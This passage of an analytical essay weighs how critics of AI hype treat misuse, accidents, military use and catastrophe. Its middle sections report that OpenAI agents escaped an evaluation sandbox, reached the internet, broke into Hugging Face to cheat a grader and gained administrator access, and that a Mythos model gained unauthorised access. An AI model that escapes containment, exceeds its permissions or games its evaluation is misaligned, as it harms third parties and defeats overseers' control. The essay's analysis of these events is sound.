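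| Bender and Hanna, podcast of April 2025 | Mentions a biological weapon only as something a rogue AI would use | The AI "kills off humanity with this quiet spreading biological weapon" |
| Bender and Hanna, podcast of May 2026 | Does not raise their use by people | Maréchal says that nuclear weapons "do exist and have been tested" |
| Jacobin, Seymour's description of the doom scenario | Mentions them only as something a rogue AI would use | A defecting AI might "take control of bioweapons laboratories" |
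| Jones | Accepts the danger, but attributes it to a rogue AI | "The risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure" |

The sixth chapter of *The AI Con*, which contains the book's main argument about doomers, is less clear about misuse. According to *"The AI Con" Con*, Bender and Hanna summarise the doom scenario as machines that become "sentient" enough to have interests of their own, and they object that people ignore actual suffering in favour of "hypothetical threats of rogue algorithms". Both remarks are about machines that act on their own, so they don't show what Bender and Hanna think about people using AI to make weapons. The reviewer replies that if AI enabled people to develop existential bioweapons, this would be bad for people in poor countries too.

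Three other works that Bender and Hanna recommend are also hard to classify. The abstract of Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL is about AGI, and Becker's remark in *The Atlantic* is about superintelligence. Seymour cites *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's reported history of OpenAI, for how early investors such as Musk talked up the danger. Musk argued that climate change is bad but won't kill everyone, whereas AI could. These passages are too narrow to show how the paper, Becker's book or Hao's book treats misuse.

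### Torres on people who would kill everyone

Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL paper, once took the risk of deliberate mass killing very seriously. Around 2018, before turning against longtermism, Torres wrote academic papers about people who would destroy humanity if they could. Torres worried about dual-use technology, such as genetic engineering, which has both peaceful and destructive uses. As it becomes cheaper and easier to use, smaller groups can do more damage, until a lone fanatic might be able to do as much harm as only a state could before.

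This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or on language models, which in 2018 could barely write a coherent paragraph. Torres could therefore still believe all of it while thinking that chatbots make no difference to a would-be mass murderer.

Someone can give up longtermism and still fear an engineered plague, because its victims would be people alive at the time, many of them poor, rather than hypothetical people in the far future. Torres's rejection of longtermism is therefore no evidence that Torres changed position on misuse.

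### A book would do as well

Alkhatib makes the critics' most direct argument about weapons in the podcast episode on DeepMind. The company had tested its models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (setting up and running copies of themselves) and reasoning about themselves. For a fifth category, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it had only a preliminary framework in an appendix. Alkhatib called this category "the fundraising thing", which Google could take to the Department of Defense. He didn't believe a language model would help anyone build a nuclear bomb more than a book on the subject would. Bender added that any effective system for finding information would help just as much.

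These critics are asking about uplift, though they don't use the word. A model that repeats information already available in libraries adds little to the danger, and California's SB 53 reflects this reasoning by excluding risks from publicly accessible information.

But Alkhatib's example, the nuclear bomb, is the one that best supports his argument. The main obstacle to building one is getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium, which neither a book nor a chatbot can supply. Biological materials are much easier to get, so lack of knowledge is a larger part of the obstacle. Someone whose experiment has failed can also describe it to a model and ask what went wrong, which they can't do with a book. How much this helps has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may change as models improve. Alkhatib was speaking in June 2024 about Gemini 1.0. By April 2025, as *how to solve ai biosecurity*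 recounts, OpenAI had concluded that its models were getting close to substantially increasing the risk of bioterrorism.

### Skill at the bench

A critic could also argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. A person also has to grow the organism, keep it alive and find a way to spread it. Much of the skill this takes is tacit, learned by doing the work beside someone who already has it.

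Bender makes a very similar argument about jobs, though she and Hanna don't make it about weapons in the podcast episodes. Maréchal had explained that a computer couldn't do her work, because most of it is mentoring people and negotiating relationships. Bender concluded that work in general is "not just the words that we say or write" while doing it. If that is true of policy work, it should be at least as true of laboratory work.

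This may be the best reason to doubt that chatbots will enable complete beginners to make pathogens. It is less reassuring about people with some training, who can already handle the equipment and may be missing only a few steps. It hardly applies to cyberattacks, because an attacker's work consists largely of reading and writing code, which language models can do, and nobody has to carry out the result by hand.

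### Unreliable helpers

In a Scientific American essay, Hanna and Bender compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer any question with a random stock phrase. They write that people frame prompts as questions and interpret the output as answers. If the comparison is accurate, a terrorist who relied on a language model would waste a lot of time and might be injured or killed by following its answers.

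They meant this as a warning to people who rely on chatbots for teaching, health care or legal advice. It is a reason not to fear misuse only where mistakes are hard to recover from. Mistakes in biology often are, because a wrong instruction can waste weeks of work and a beginner may not be able to tell which instruction was wrong. In hacking, an attacker can usually run a piece of code at once to see whether it breaks into the target, and try again if it doesn't, so a model that fails nine times out of ten may still be useful.

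### Warnings from the people selling the product

Critics applied the argument about profit to cyberattacks in April 2026, when Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" that had worked, because many reporters were repeating the company's talking points. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, suggested that Mythos might be little more than an earlier Anthropic model tuned for a few benchmarks. He concluded that people should disregard nearly everything AI companies say about their products until outsiders have checked it. In their reading list, Bender and colleagues recommend an interview in which the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf criticises the "purposely vague language" about Mythos.

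Hanna questions the measurements. In the episode on the Sanders panel, she discussed SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The best score had risen from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent for Mythos. She objected that success on such tests doesn't show that a model can do the same kind of work in practice. Bender added that nobody outside the company knows what is in the training data, which may include the answers. These are good reasons to distrust a score, but they apply less to a working attack on software that wasn't in the training data, which is a better test of hacking ability.

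DeepMind's researchers reported finding no strong dangerous capabilities in the company's own models, only early warning signs. A company that wanted to frighten people into buying would be unlikely to choose that result, so the paper is an awkward example for critics who suspect a sales pitch. Bender still called the exercise nonsense. She skipped the cybersecurity tests and several others, calling them "equally baseless". Alkhatib compared DeepMind's researchers to someone who asks whether your chair has come to life and started eating you, and who expects thanks for raising the matter when you say no. But AI models, unlike chairs, improve from year to year, so a test that a model fails today is useful if somebody repeats it on the next one.

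Some of their complaints about method are stronger than others. In one experiment, DeepMind measured how much of a £20 bonus people gave to charity after talking to a chatbot. Alkhatib said the researchers could not claim even a small effect, because the error bars overlapped. That rule is too strict, since two 95 percent confidence intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the two estimates is statistically significant. He raised a stronger objection when he asked why anyone would measure danger by gifts to a genuine charity.

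Bender objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the results, because DeepMind had tested versions of the models that lacked the safety training its public products receive. Testing those versions was sensible for a question about misuse, since a determined attacker will try to get around the safety training. But it means outsiders have to take the company's word for the results, which Newport says they should refuse to do. His rule therefore gives independent testers a reason to ask for access to those versions.

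## What these critics say about accidents, critical systems and military use

The critics say much more about accidents than about weapons, mostly in the language of product safety. They ask what a system is for, how its makers tested it, who connected it to something important and who is liable when it fails. Their low opinion of language models makes them doubt the danger of misuse but worry about accidents.

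### Products without a specification

Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL is mostly a history of ideas, but it also makes the engineering argument that nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they end by urging researchers to build "well-defined and well-scoped systems" instead.

The argument depends on how engineers establish that a product is safe. They start with a specification of what the product must do, under which conditions, and how often it may fail. For a program that looks for tumours in breast scans, the specification would state the type of scanner, the range of patients and the acceptable rate of missed tumours. Testers can then collect scans that fit the specification and count the misses. If a hospital later uses the program on a different group of patients, it is clear from the specification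 that the test doesn't cover them.

A developer who wants to build a machine that can do anything cannot write such a document. Without a list of conditions to sample from, testers can't say how the machine will behave in the next situation, however many tests it passes. On this view, building the machine is unsafe engineering, even with the best intentions. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper, makes a related argument about science, that researchers should replace AGI with specific engineering and social goals because a vague goal makes it hard to say what counts as good work.

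One objection is that computers are general-purpose too. Regulators don't certify a processor for every possible use, but they do certify the insulin pump that contains one. A company could likewise put a general model inside a narrow product and test the product. Such testing works better for products built on processors than for those built on language models, because a processor carries out its instructions very reliably, while a language model may fail on an input similar to ones it handled correctly. The critics' argument is therefore strong against anyone who calls a general model safe without specifying a use, but for a narrow product built on such a model, it is mainly a case for more testing.

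If a general model can't be tested for safety, nobody can show that it won't help someone make a weapon, which is a problem for critics who dismiss misuse. A system with a clear, narrow purpose, such as a program that selects bombing targets, can also do harm.

Gebru applied the same idea to the law when she complained to Democracy Now! in October 2026 that executives talk about superintelligence instead of "faulty, unreliable systems". Under existing law, a company that sells a faulty product may have to pay for the damage.

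Hanna is more interested in who connects these systems to other things. On Sanders's panel, the AI researcher David Krueger had said that people who worry about losing control of AI are thinking of autonomous agents, not chatbots. Bender dismissed agents as text generators that somebody has hooked up to other software, so that random actions happen in the world. Hanna objected that Krueger had ignored which critical systems people were connecting agents to, and so had taken responsibility away from the many decision-makers in government and business who allow it.

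Krueger and Hanna disagree less than the mockery suggests, since both worry about software that acts without supervision. Hanna adds that somebody gave the software its access and could have refused, which is close to Marcus's point that access often matters more than intelligence. Her remark also suggests a policy of deciding, system by system, where to ban language models.

### Nuclear licences and military targets

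The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, has proposed such a prohibition for nuclear licensing. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, audited high-risk systems such as those inside nuclear power plants and later worked for OpenAI as a contractor on system safety (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

One of the two dangers Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) describe in *Fission for Algorithms* comes from governments that want new nuclear plants quickly to power data centers. Radiation rules have long rested on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Regulators therefore require operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf defend both principles against recent attempts to relax them. They argue that governments are making regulators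 less independent in the name of an AI arms race, and that society may tolerate more radiation exposure as a result. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning, and it is a structural risk of the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

The other danger comes from using generative AI to speed up licensing. Applicants have to submit a very large number of documents to show that the plant will be safe. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* cites research showing that language models give inaccurate answers, make things up and overgeneralise scientific conclusions. It warns that even tiny errors could have catastrophic consequences, including widespread radiation exposure, and asks the federal government to ban generative AI from the process.

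An error in a document could lead to a release of radiation only if it concerned something important, the engineers and reviewers missed it, and the plant then ran into the conditions in which it mattered. Some of the evidence is also old. One cited study, from November 2024, tested models on short factual questions, at which they have since improved.

But the case for a ban doesn't depend on old error rates. American regulators aim to keep severe damage to a reactor core below about once in 10,000 years of operation. A model's score on a few thousand test questions can't show that errors in its documents will be rare enough to meet that target, especially if governments are hurrying the reviewers who should catch them. Supporters of the software would need to show how often serious errors get past review, and Gebru and Torres would add that supporters need a precise specification first.

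Khlaaf wrote *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on the military use of foundation models, with Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other people adapt for their own uses. They argue that policymakers have concentrated on whether such models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In their view, this hypothetical danger has drawn attention away from the present danger of armed forces already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. Mistakes in these uses can kill civilians and escalate a conflict. They also fear that hostile states could exploit the personal data on which companies train commercial models. They suggest that armed forces may need to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial models.

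This repeats the argument about distraction, with biological weapons in place of extinction. Many of the critics' texts don't discuss weapons, but *Mind the Gap* considers the danger of biological weapons and ranks it below military use. Evidence that people neglect military use doesn't show that the danger from biological weapons is small, though. The paper argues more persuasively for paying attention to air strikes than for turning attention away from pathogens.

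The war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on 28 February 2026 may be an example of what they warned about. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

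Outdated intelligence could have led to the same strike without any AI. If AI contributed, it may have done so by speeding up targeting, because people who approve more than 1,000 targets in a day have little time to check whether old information about a building is still correct. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the strike illustrates how such a failure could happen but is weaker evidence that one did.

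Khlaaf and her colleagues come close to stating the equivalence thesis. In the AI Now Institute's summaries of its staff's press appearances in autumn 2026, Khlaaf calls threats of extinction "fear-mongering" and says that claims nobody can disprove resemble religious arguments. Her colleague Boyan Milanov says that doomerism has no basis in scientific work, and that companies which call for regulation want to set their own standards. Amba Kak, who helps run the institute, thinks doomsday warnings have let companies present themselves as the only ones able to solve problems they created.

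These arguments take up what the equivalence thesis says about profit and evidence, but not its central claim that doomers and boosters share one belief. Khlaaf's main complaint is about method. She points out that engineers already have a rigorous discipline of risk assessment, and she wants people who predict catastrophe to meet its standards. A doomer could in principle answer her with a better assessment, which would not answer an objection to the doomer's motives or ideology.

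### What OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face

The critics' approach to accidents had its most public test in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had left the environment where it was evaluating how well they could attack other software. They had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to the evaluation.

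OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, traces the incident back to May, when OpenAI was training several research models, one of which later carried out most of the attack. Many copies of a model, called agents, were running at once. Some had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another but found ways to do both. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. The managers who dealt with a resulting outage in early July didn't know how much it mattered, so they had the affected system rebuilt and restarted the tests. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day the company's timeline records the rebuild.

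Over the following days they broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, the same day agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research computing clusters.

The harm was limited. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI later added that agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset and had used four accounts on other services. It said its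 own customers' data was unaffected.

Most of this effort didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check.

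### Loss of control or negligence

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its agents had taken dangerous actions that no human directed. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked in Booth's article what people should expect of much more powerful models if OpenAI couldn't contain this one. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected something like this and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it.

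Eryk Salvaggio rejects this account in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the essay that Bender and colleagues recommend. He points to human decisions: OpenAI switched off the safeguards, gave the models tasks that no model had ever solved, left them connected to a service that could reach the internet, and didn't monitor them. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, but he thinks a company that trains a model to find security flaws should expect it to find them and prepare for that. He worries more about people who stop using their own intelligence and then blame the machine than about machines becoming intelligent.

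Khlaaf agrees, saying in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI by excusing the company and making its products seem unstoppable.

Some critics went further and treated the disclosure as marketing. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, compared it with OpenAI's 2019 announcement that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, after which Microsoft invested $1 billion. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, similarly said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that OpenAI needed money and that investors hear a story about danger as one about power. Altman later claimed that the singularity had already begun, which Bender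 and colleagues cite as a reason for devoting a podcast episode to the affair.

Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the authorities before learning that OpenAI was involved, so the break-in was not a publicity stunt. The disclosure also carried risks for OpenAI. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have crossed a threshold at which the company's own policy required it to pause their development. OpenAI may have worded the disclosure to impress investors, but that doesn't explain why its models attacked another company.

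The other two readings lead to different expectations and different policies.

| | Loss of control | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Capable models pursue a goal by means that nobody chose | Managers removed safeguards, left a connection open and failed to watch |
| What to expect | Worse incidents as models improve, even at careful companies | Few incidents at companies that follow ordinary security practice |
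| Remedy | Research on making models behave as intended, and slower development until it succeeds | Liability, independent inspection, and tests on physically isolated computers |

Some of the evidence supports the critics. Khlaaf told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents on its ordinary coding platform, but not by default on the separate system it uses for evaluations. This helps explain why more than a week passed between the first steps against Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert.

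Other evidence is harder to explain by carelessness in one test. The forbidden behaviour began during training in May, and agents got out again almost as soon as staff had rebuilt the system. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating became more common during a training run, which rewarded some of it. Booth reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos had also gained unauthorised access that spring, and that a researcher found out from an email the model sent him. Carelessness at both companies could explain these incidents, but so could a tendency that capable models share.

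The readings are also less opposed than their supporters suggest. Legal negligence usually requires foreseeable harm. Salvaggio's charge against OpenAI therefore depends on the claim that models trained in this way will predictably attack things nobody told them to attack, which is much of what people mean by loss of control. He would object to the phrase because it leaves out the people responsible. But an engineer deciding how strong a barrier to build needs to know what the model is likely to do, whoever is to blame.

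The agents' mistake about the grader can likewise support either side, because a system can pursue a foolish goal and still be very good at breaking into servers. The mistake looks like the unreliable software that critics say language models are. It also resembles the paper-clip story on a small scale, since the agents persistently pursued a badly chosen goal and did real damage on the way.

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* both that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them otherwise, and that competition gives a company little reason to impose safety controls voluntarily. The fatal Uber crash of 2018 had a similar mix of causes.

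OpenAI's agents had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay fits the critics' reading, because either OpenAI knew about the breach sooner and chose not to report it, or nobody there was watching closely enough to notice.

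The critics' remedies are already partly in use. Gravestein (2026) reports in *The Great Misalignment* that fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence about the hack. Torres calls the hack a felony for which nobody at the company has answered. Khlaaf wants AI companies to face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking do. Existing law leaves a gap, since Booth notes that the harm thresholds in California's SB 53 and a similar New York law are so high that OpenAI had no duty to disclose the incident.

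People who read the incident as a loss of control want something more drastic. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the incident was a warning "to not make them smarter", which would probably take international cooperation. Liability might achieve part of this by making reckless development expensive, but it would do little about a harm too large for any company to pay for.

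OpenAI's list of repairs combines ideas from both sides, with more isolated test environments and less internet access, but also stricter checks on how models behave throughout training. Isolation is the critics' most convincing proposal for tests. It is less useful for products, because customers buy agents to work with their email, code and company records, which a fully isolated agent couldn't do. Outside the laboratory, Hanna's question about which systems people should connect to AI is therefore more important than how well the AI can be isolated.

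### Could such failures kill on a mass scale?

In an op-ed for The Guardian on 1 October 2026, Gebru and Bender wrote that a series of events "almost got us to armageddon". They attributed this to a government's reliance on error-prone systems that companies market as nearly superintelligent, not to a rogue superintelligence. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) quotes the op-ed at length.

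They were referring to a CNN report of 18 September. American forces had planned to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Aircraft and soldiers were ready. At the last moment, officials checked the intelligence report and discovered that somebody had produced it with a chatbot's help and that it was wrong about the cargo. Gebru and Bender think a clash between the two countries could have quickly escalated into a world war.

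This is a clear example of an accident that doesn't require a very capable AI, because the chatbot only had to be wrong and believed. It also extends Marcetic's argument in Jacobin that exaggerated claims about AI encourage people to trust it in war. Marcetic argued that this hype leads to bad decisions, and they add that it could lead to the deaths of millions.

The evidence is thin, however. Gebru and Bender acknowledge that no other major outlet had verified the story, and Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, also relies on CNN's sources. The lack of confirmation may partly explain why, as Gebru and Bender complain, the near miss caused no alarm among lawmakers or in the press. It is also unclear whether marketing contributed to the officials' trust in the report.

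The idea that a boarding party would lead to a world war is also a guess. Bender and Hanna reject estimates of p(doom) because they rest on no data, and there is very little data on how often a fight over one ship would lead to nuclear war. But this scenario needs no new invention, since chatbots, warships and nuclear weapons all exist, and much cruder machines have caused nuclear false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty judged the warning to be false.

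Other critics used the ship in the same way. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) contrasted a real doomsday scenario with the imaginary ones that occupy the technology world. Two weeks earlier, before CNN's report, Lennard (2026) had complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore "AI war machines".

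Torres (2026) takes a more radical position in *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, arguing that it is "past time to shut them all down". Torres lists the near miss beside the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian government, but also believes that a superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction even if its makers made it "safe" by their own standards. Torres, who co-wrote the critics' main work on the ideology behind AGI, therefore fears both unreliable systems and superintelligent ones.

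This literature began with wrongful arrests and biased software, and claims on this scale are recent. AI Now's warning about widespread radiation exposure comes from work from November 2025, and the op-ed appeared almost a year later. In all these cases, the deaths would come from reactors or weapons that governments and companies already control, after somebody in charge had trusted a faulty system. Gebru and Bender offer the Chinese ship as a reason to stop worrying about superintelligence, but it could equally be a reason to plan for an AI catastrophe that superintelligence doesn't cause.

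## Superintelligence sceptics who still plan for catastrophe

Several writers who reject the idea of superintelligence already plan for catastrophe. The most detailed plan is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They had earlier attacked exaggerated claims about AI in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because firms and public bodies need that long to reorganise around a new technology.

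Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They doubt that anyone can rank people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, and they point out that AI tools make people more capable too. They prefer to discuss capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect capability to increase indefinitely. But they think a capable system can cause a catastrophe only if it gets power, and that people can prevent it from getting power. People who fear superintelligence expect prevention to fail, so they concentrate on making sure even a very powerful machine would act as its makers intend.

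### Accidents and arms races

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the companies that build and use AI mainly responsible for preventing accidents. They argue that unreliable products often lose customers, and that regulators should step in where that isn't enough. They also find that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because complex models fail in ways that testers miss. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data partly gave away the answer.

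Engineers have many ways to limit such failures. A circuit breaker stops a system that crosses a safety limit, and the rule of "least privilege" limits a program's access to what its task requires. That rule generalizes Hanna's question about who connects AI to critical systems.

The essay also describes a catastrophic accident that needs no superintelligence. If one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy an enormous amount of data, and the company's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think the concentration of power would be the bigger problem in that case, which is one reason they want many competing suppliers.

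An arms race could weaken these safeguards, because careful companies might lose business to reckless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races have happened in many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and that regulators ended them by making companies pay for the harm they caused. They find the most encouragement in self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the market, while Uber, whose car killed a person in 2018, had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media is their discouraging example, since researchers still disagree about which harms the companies' algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act.

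These sceptics are less worried about a race between countries because they think a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly hurts itself. They compare AI accidents with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. The comparison fits a hospital program better than an agent with internet access, which can do harm abroad. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal, although Australia had no say in how the American company tested them.

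Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of the essay because much of it is secret and it would need a separate analysis. So their optimism about accidents doesn't extend to air strikes or the intercepted Chinese ship, the cases that most worry Khlaaf, Gebru and Bender.

### Misuse and misalignment

AI companies try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses phishing to explain why this can't be the main defence. An attacker trying to get into a large company might use AI to search social media for employees who have revealed a lot about themselves and to write each of them a convincing email, then use any passwords they hand over. The model that writes the email has no information about whether the request comes from a marketer or a criminal, because only the attacker's own software connects the steps. Its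 developers could keep criminals from getting these emails only by making it refuse all such requests, which would take a useful tool away from honest customers.

A model could judge better if it knew more about its users, but that would require access to personal data, which thieves could try to extract. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop attacks at the receiving end. Email filters catch suspicious messages, browsers block fake websites, and operating systems limit what an intruder can do. Security engineers developed these defences against human criminals, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

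Phishing is an unusually good example for this argument because a criminal's email can be almost identical to a marketer's. A refusal is more useful when someone asks for help making a virus more contagious, because that request is suspicious in itself, although a patient attacker could split it into innocent-looking questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals deter casual attackers, but think nobody should depend on refusals.

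They write that "the risk of bioweapons is real", and expect terrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. But they think bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is widely available online. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues similarly in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026). He rejects the idea of superintelligence but grants that people could use AI to design deadly, contagious viruses. He considers this risk "hardly unique to AI", and adds that the same systems could help develop vaccines.

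Alkhatib used a similar point about books to dismiss the danger, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor use it to decide where to put defences. They would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which hinders terrorists however they learned to use them. This works only if defences designed for today's few competent attackers could also cope with more of them. Kaplan's vaccines have a further difficulty, since people would have to make and distribute them while the virus was already spreading.

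Narayanan and Kapoor worry least about misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal that its makers or users didn't intend. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these dangers, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but its course was already fixed, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that nobody can know in advance.

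In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the paper-clip story ignores how organisations adopt technology. If a robot stole paper clips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would switch it off and send it back for redesign, so no such robot would get as far as running a factory. They accept that a system might behave well during tests and badly later, but they treat this as an engineering problem, and they think AI will also help developers detect deception.

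The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports only half of this argument. The agents misbehaved early, before anybody had trusted them with important work. But they were connected to the internet during the test, so another company suffered the consequences.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely on resilience, which means limiting damage through defences outside the model. They contrast it with nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for keeping a dangerous technology in few hands. Nonproliferation for AI could include export controls, licences to build powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

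They doubt that governments could enforce such restrictions for long, because many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. They also think restriction would create new dangers. If a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. A country that had relied on keeping models secret would be badly prepared if someone stole one.

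The two policies sometimes conflict. Open models give more defenders access to the technology and weaken monopolies, but they would also make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and recommend that governments encourage open models cautiously and be ready to change course. Most of their other proposals, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protections, and incentives for software makers to use AI to find flaws in their products before attackers do, would help whichever forecast is right.

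Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of this kind because they distrust numerical estimates of AI risk. An insurer can price car insurance from records of past crashes, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Bender and Hanna reject p(doom) for nearly the same reason, but they conclude that policy should concentrate on documented harms, while Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should also prepare for catastrophes whose probability nobody knows.

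### If attackers move first

Firms have to reorganise their work before they can benefit much from AI, but a criminal with a new model can start at once. If models suddenly became much better at attacking, hospitals and power companies might not yet have the money and staff to defend themselves. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly, but objected that it also develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers. He thought this could justify extraordinary measures, such as barring companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

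In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in their newsletter, renamed *AI as Normal Technology* after their essay, that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers. They wrote that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. For years people have been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

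They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down major shopping websites. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. But they argue that restricting AI would delay these risks by a few months at most, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To delay them longer, governments would have to control which models and research people publish. Nuclear nonproliferation was easier to enforce because nuclear weapons depend on a physical bottleneck, such as enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent.

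This is a good argument against relying on restriction permanently, but a delay of a few months may still be valuable. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its restricted Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. A few months is long enough to repair a browser but probably too short for a government to set up screening of DNA orders or for a poor hospital to replace its old computers, so work on resilience has to start well before the dangerous model exists.

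Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at building resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to provide money. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience will end up with harsher, less effective measures. Their warning is a reason to begin now, but it won't reassure someone who expects an attack before the government acts.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

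The *AI Snake Oil* project covered AI's present and near-term effects. In a December 2024 essay for WIRED, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the dangers of 2025 would come from human misuse, not superintelligence. They used "misuse" loosely, to cover both lawyers who relied on a chatbot's invented citations and people who made sexual deepfakes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that the success of their "normal technology" essay had persuaded them to turn to the medium term. They also corrected the impression that "normal" meant harmless or predictable. Chatbots' effects on some users' mental health had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened.

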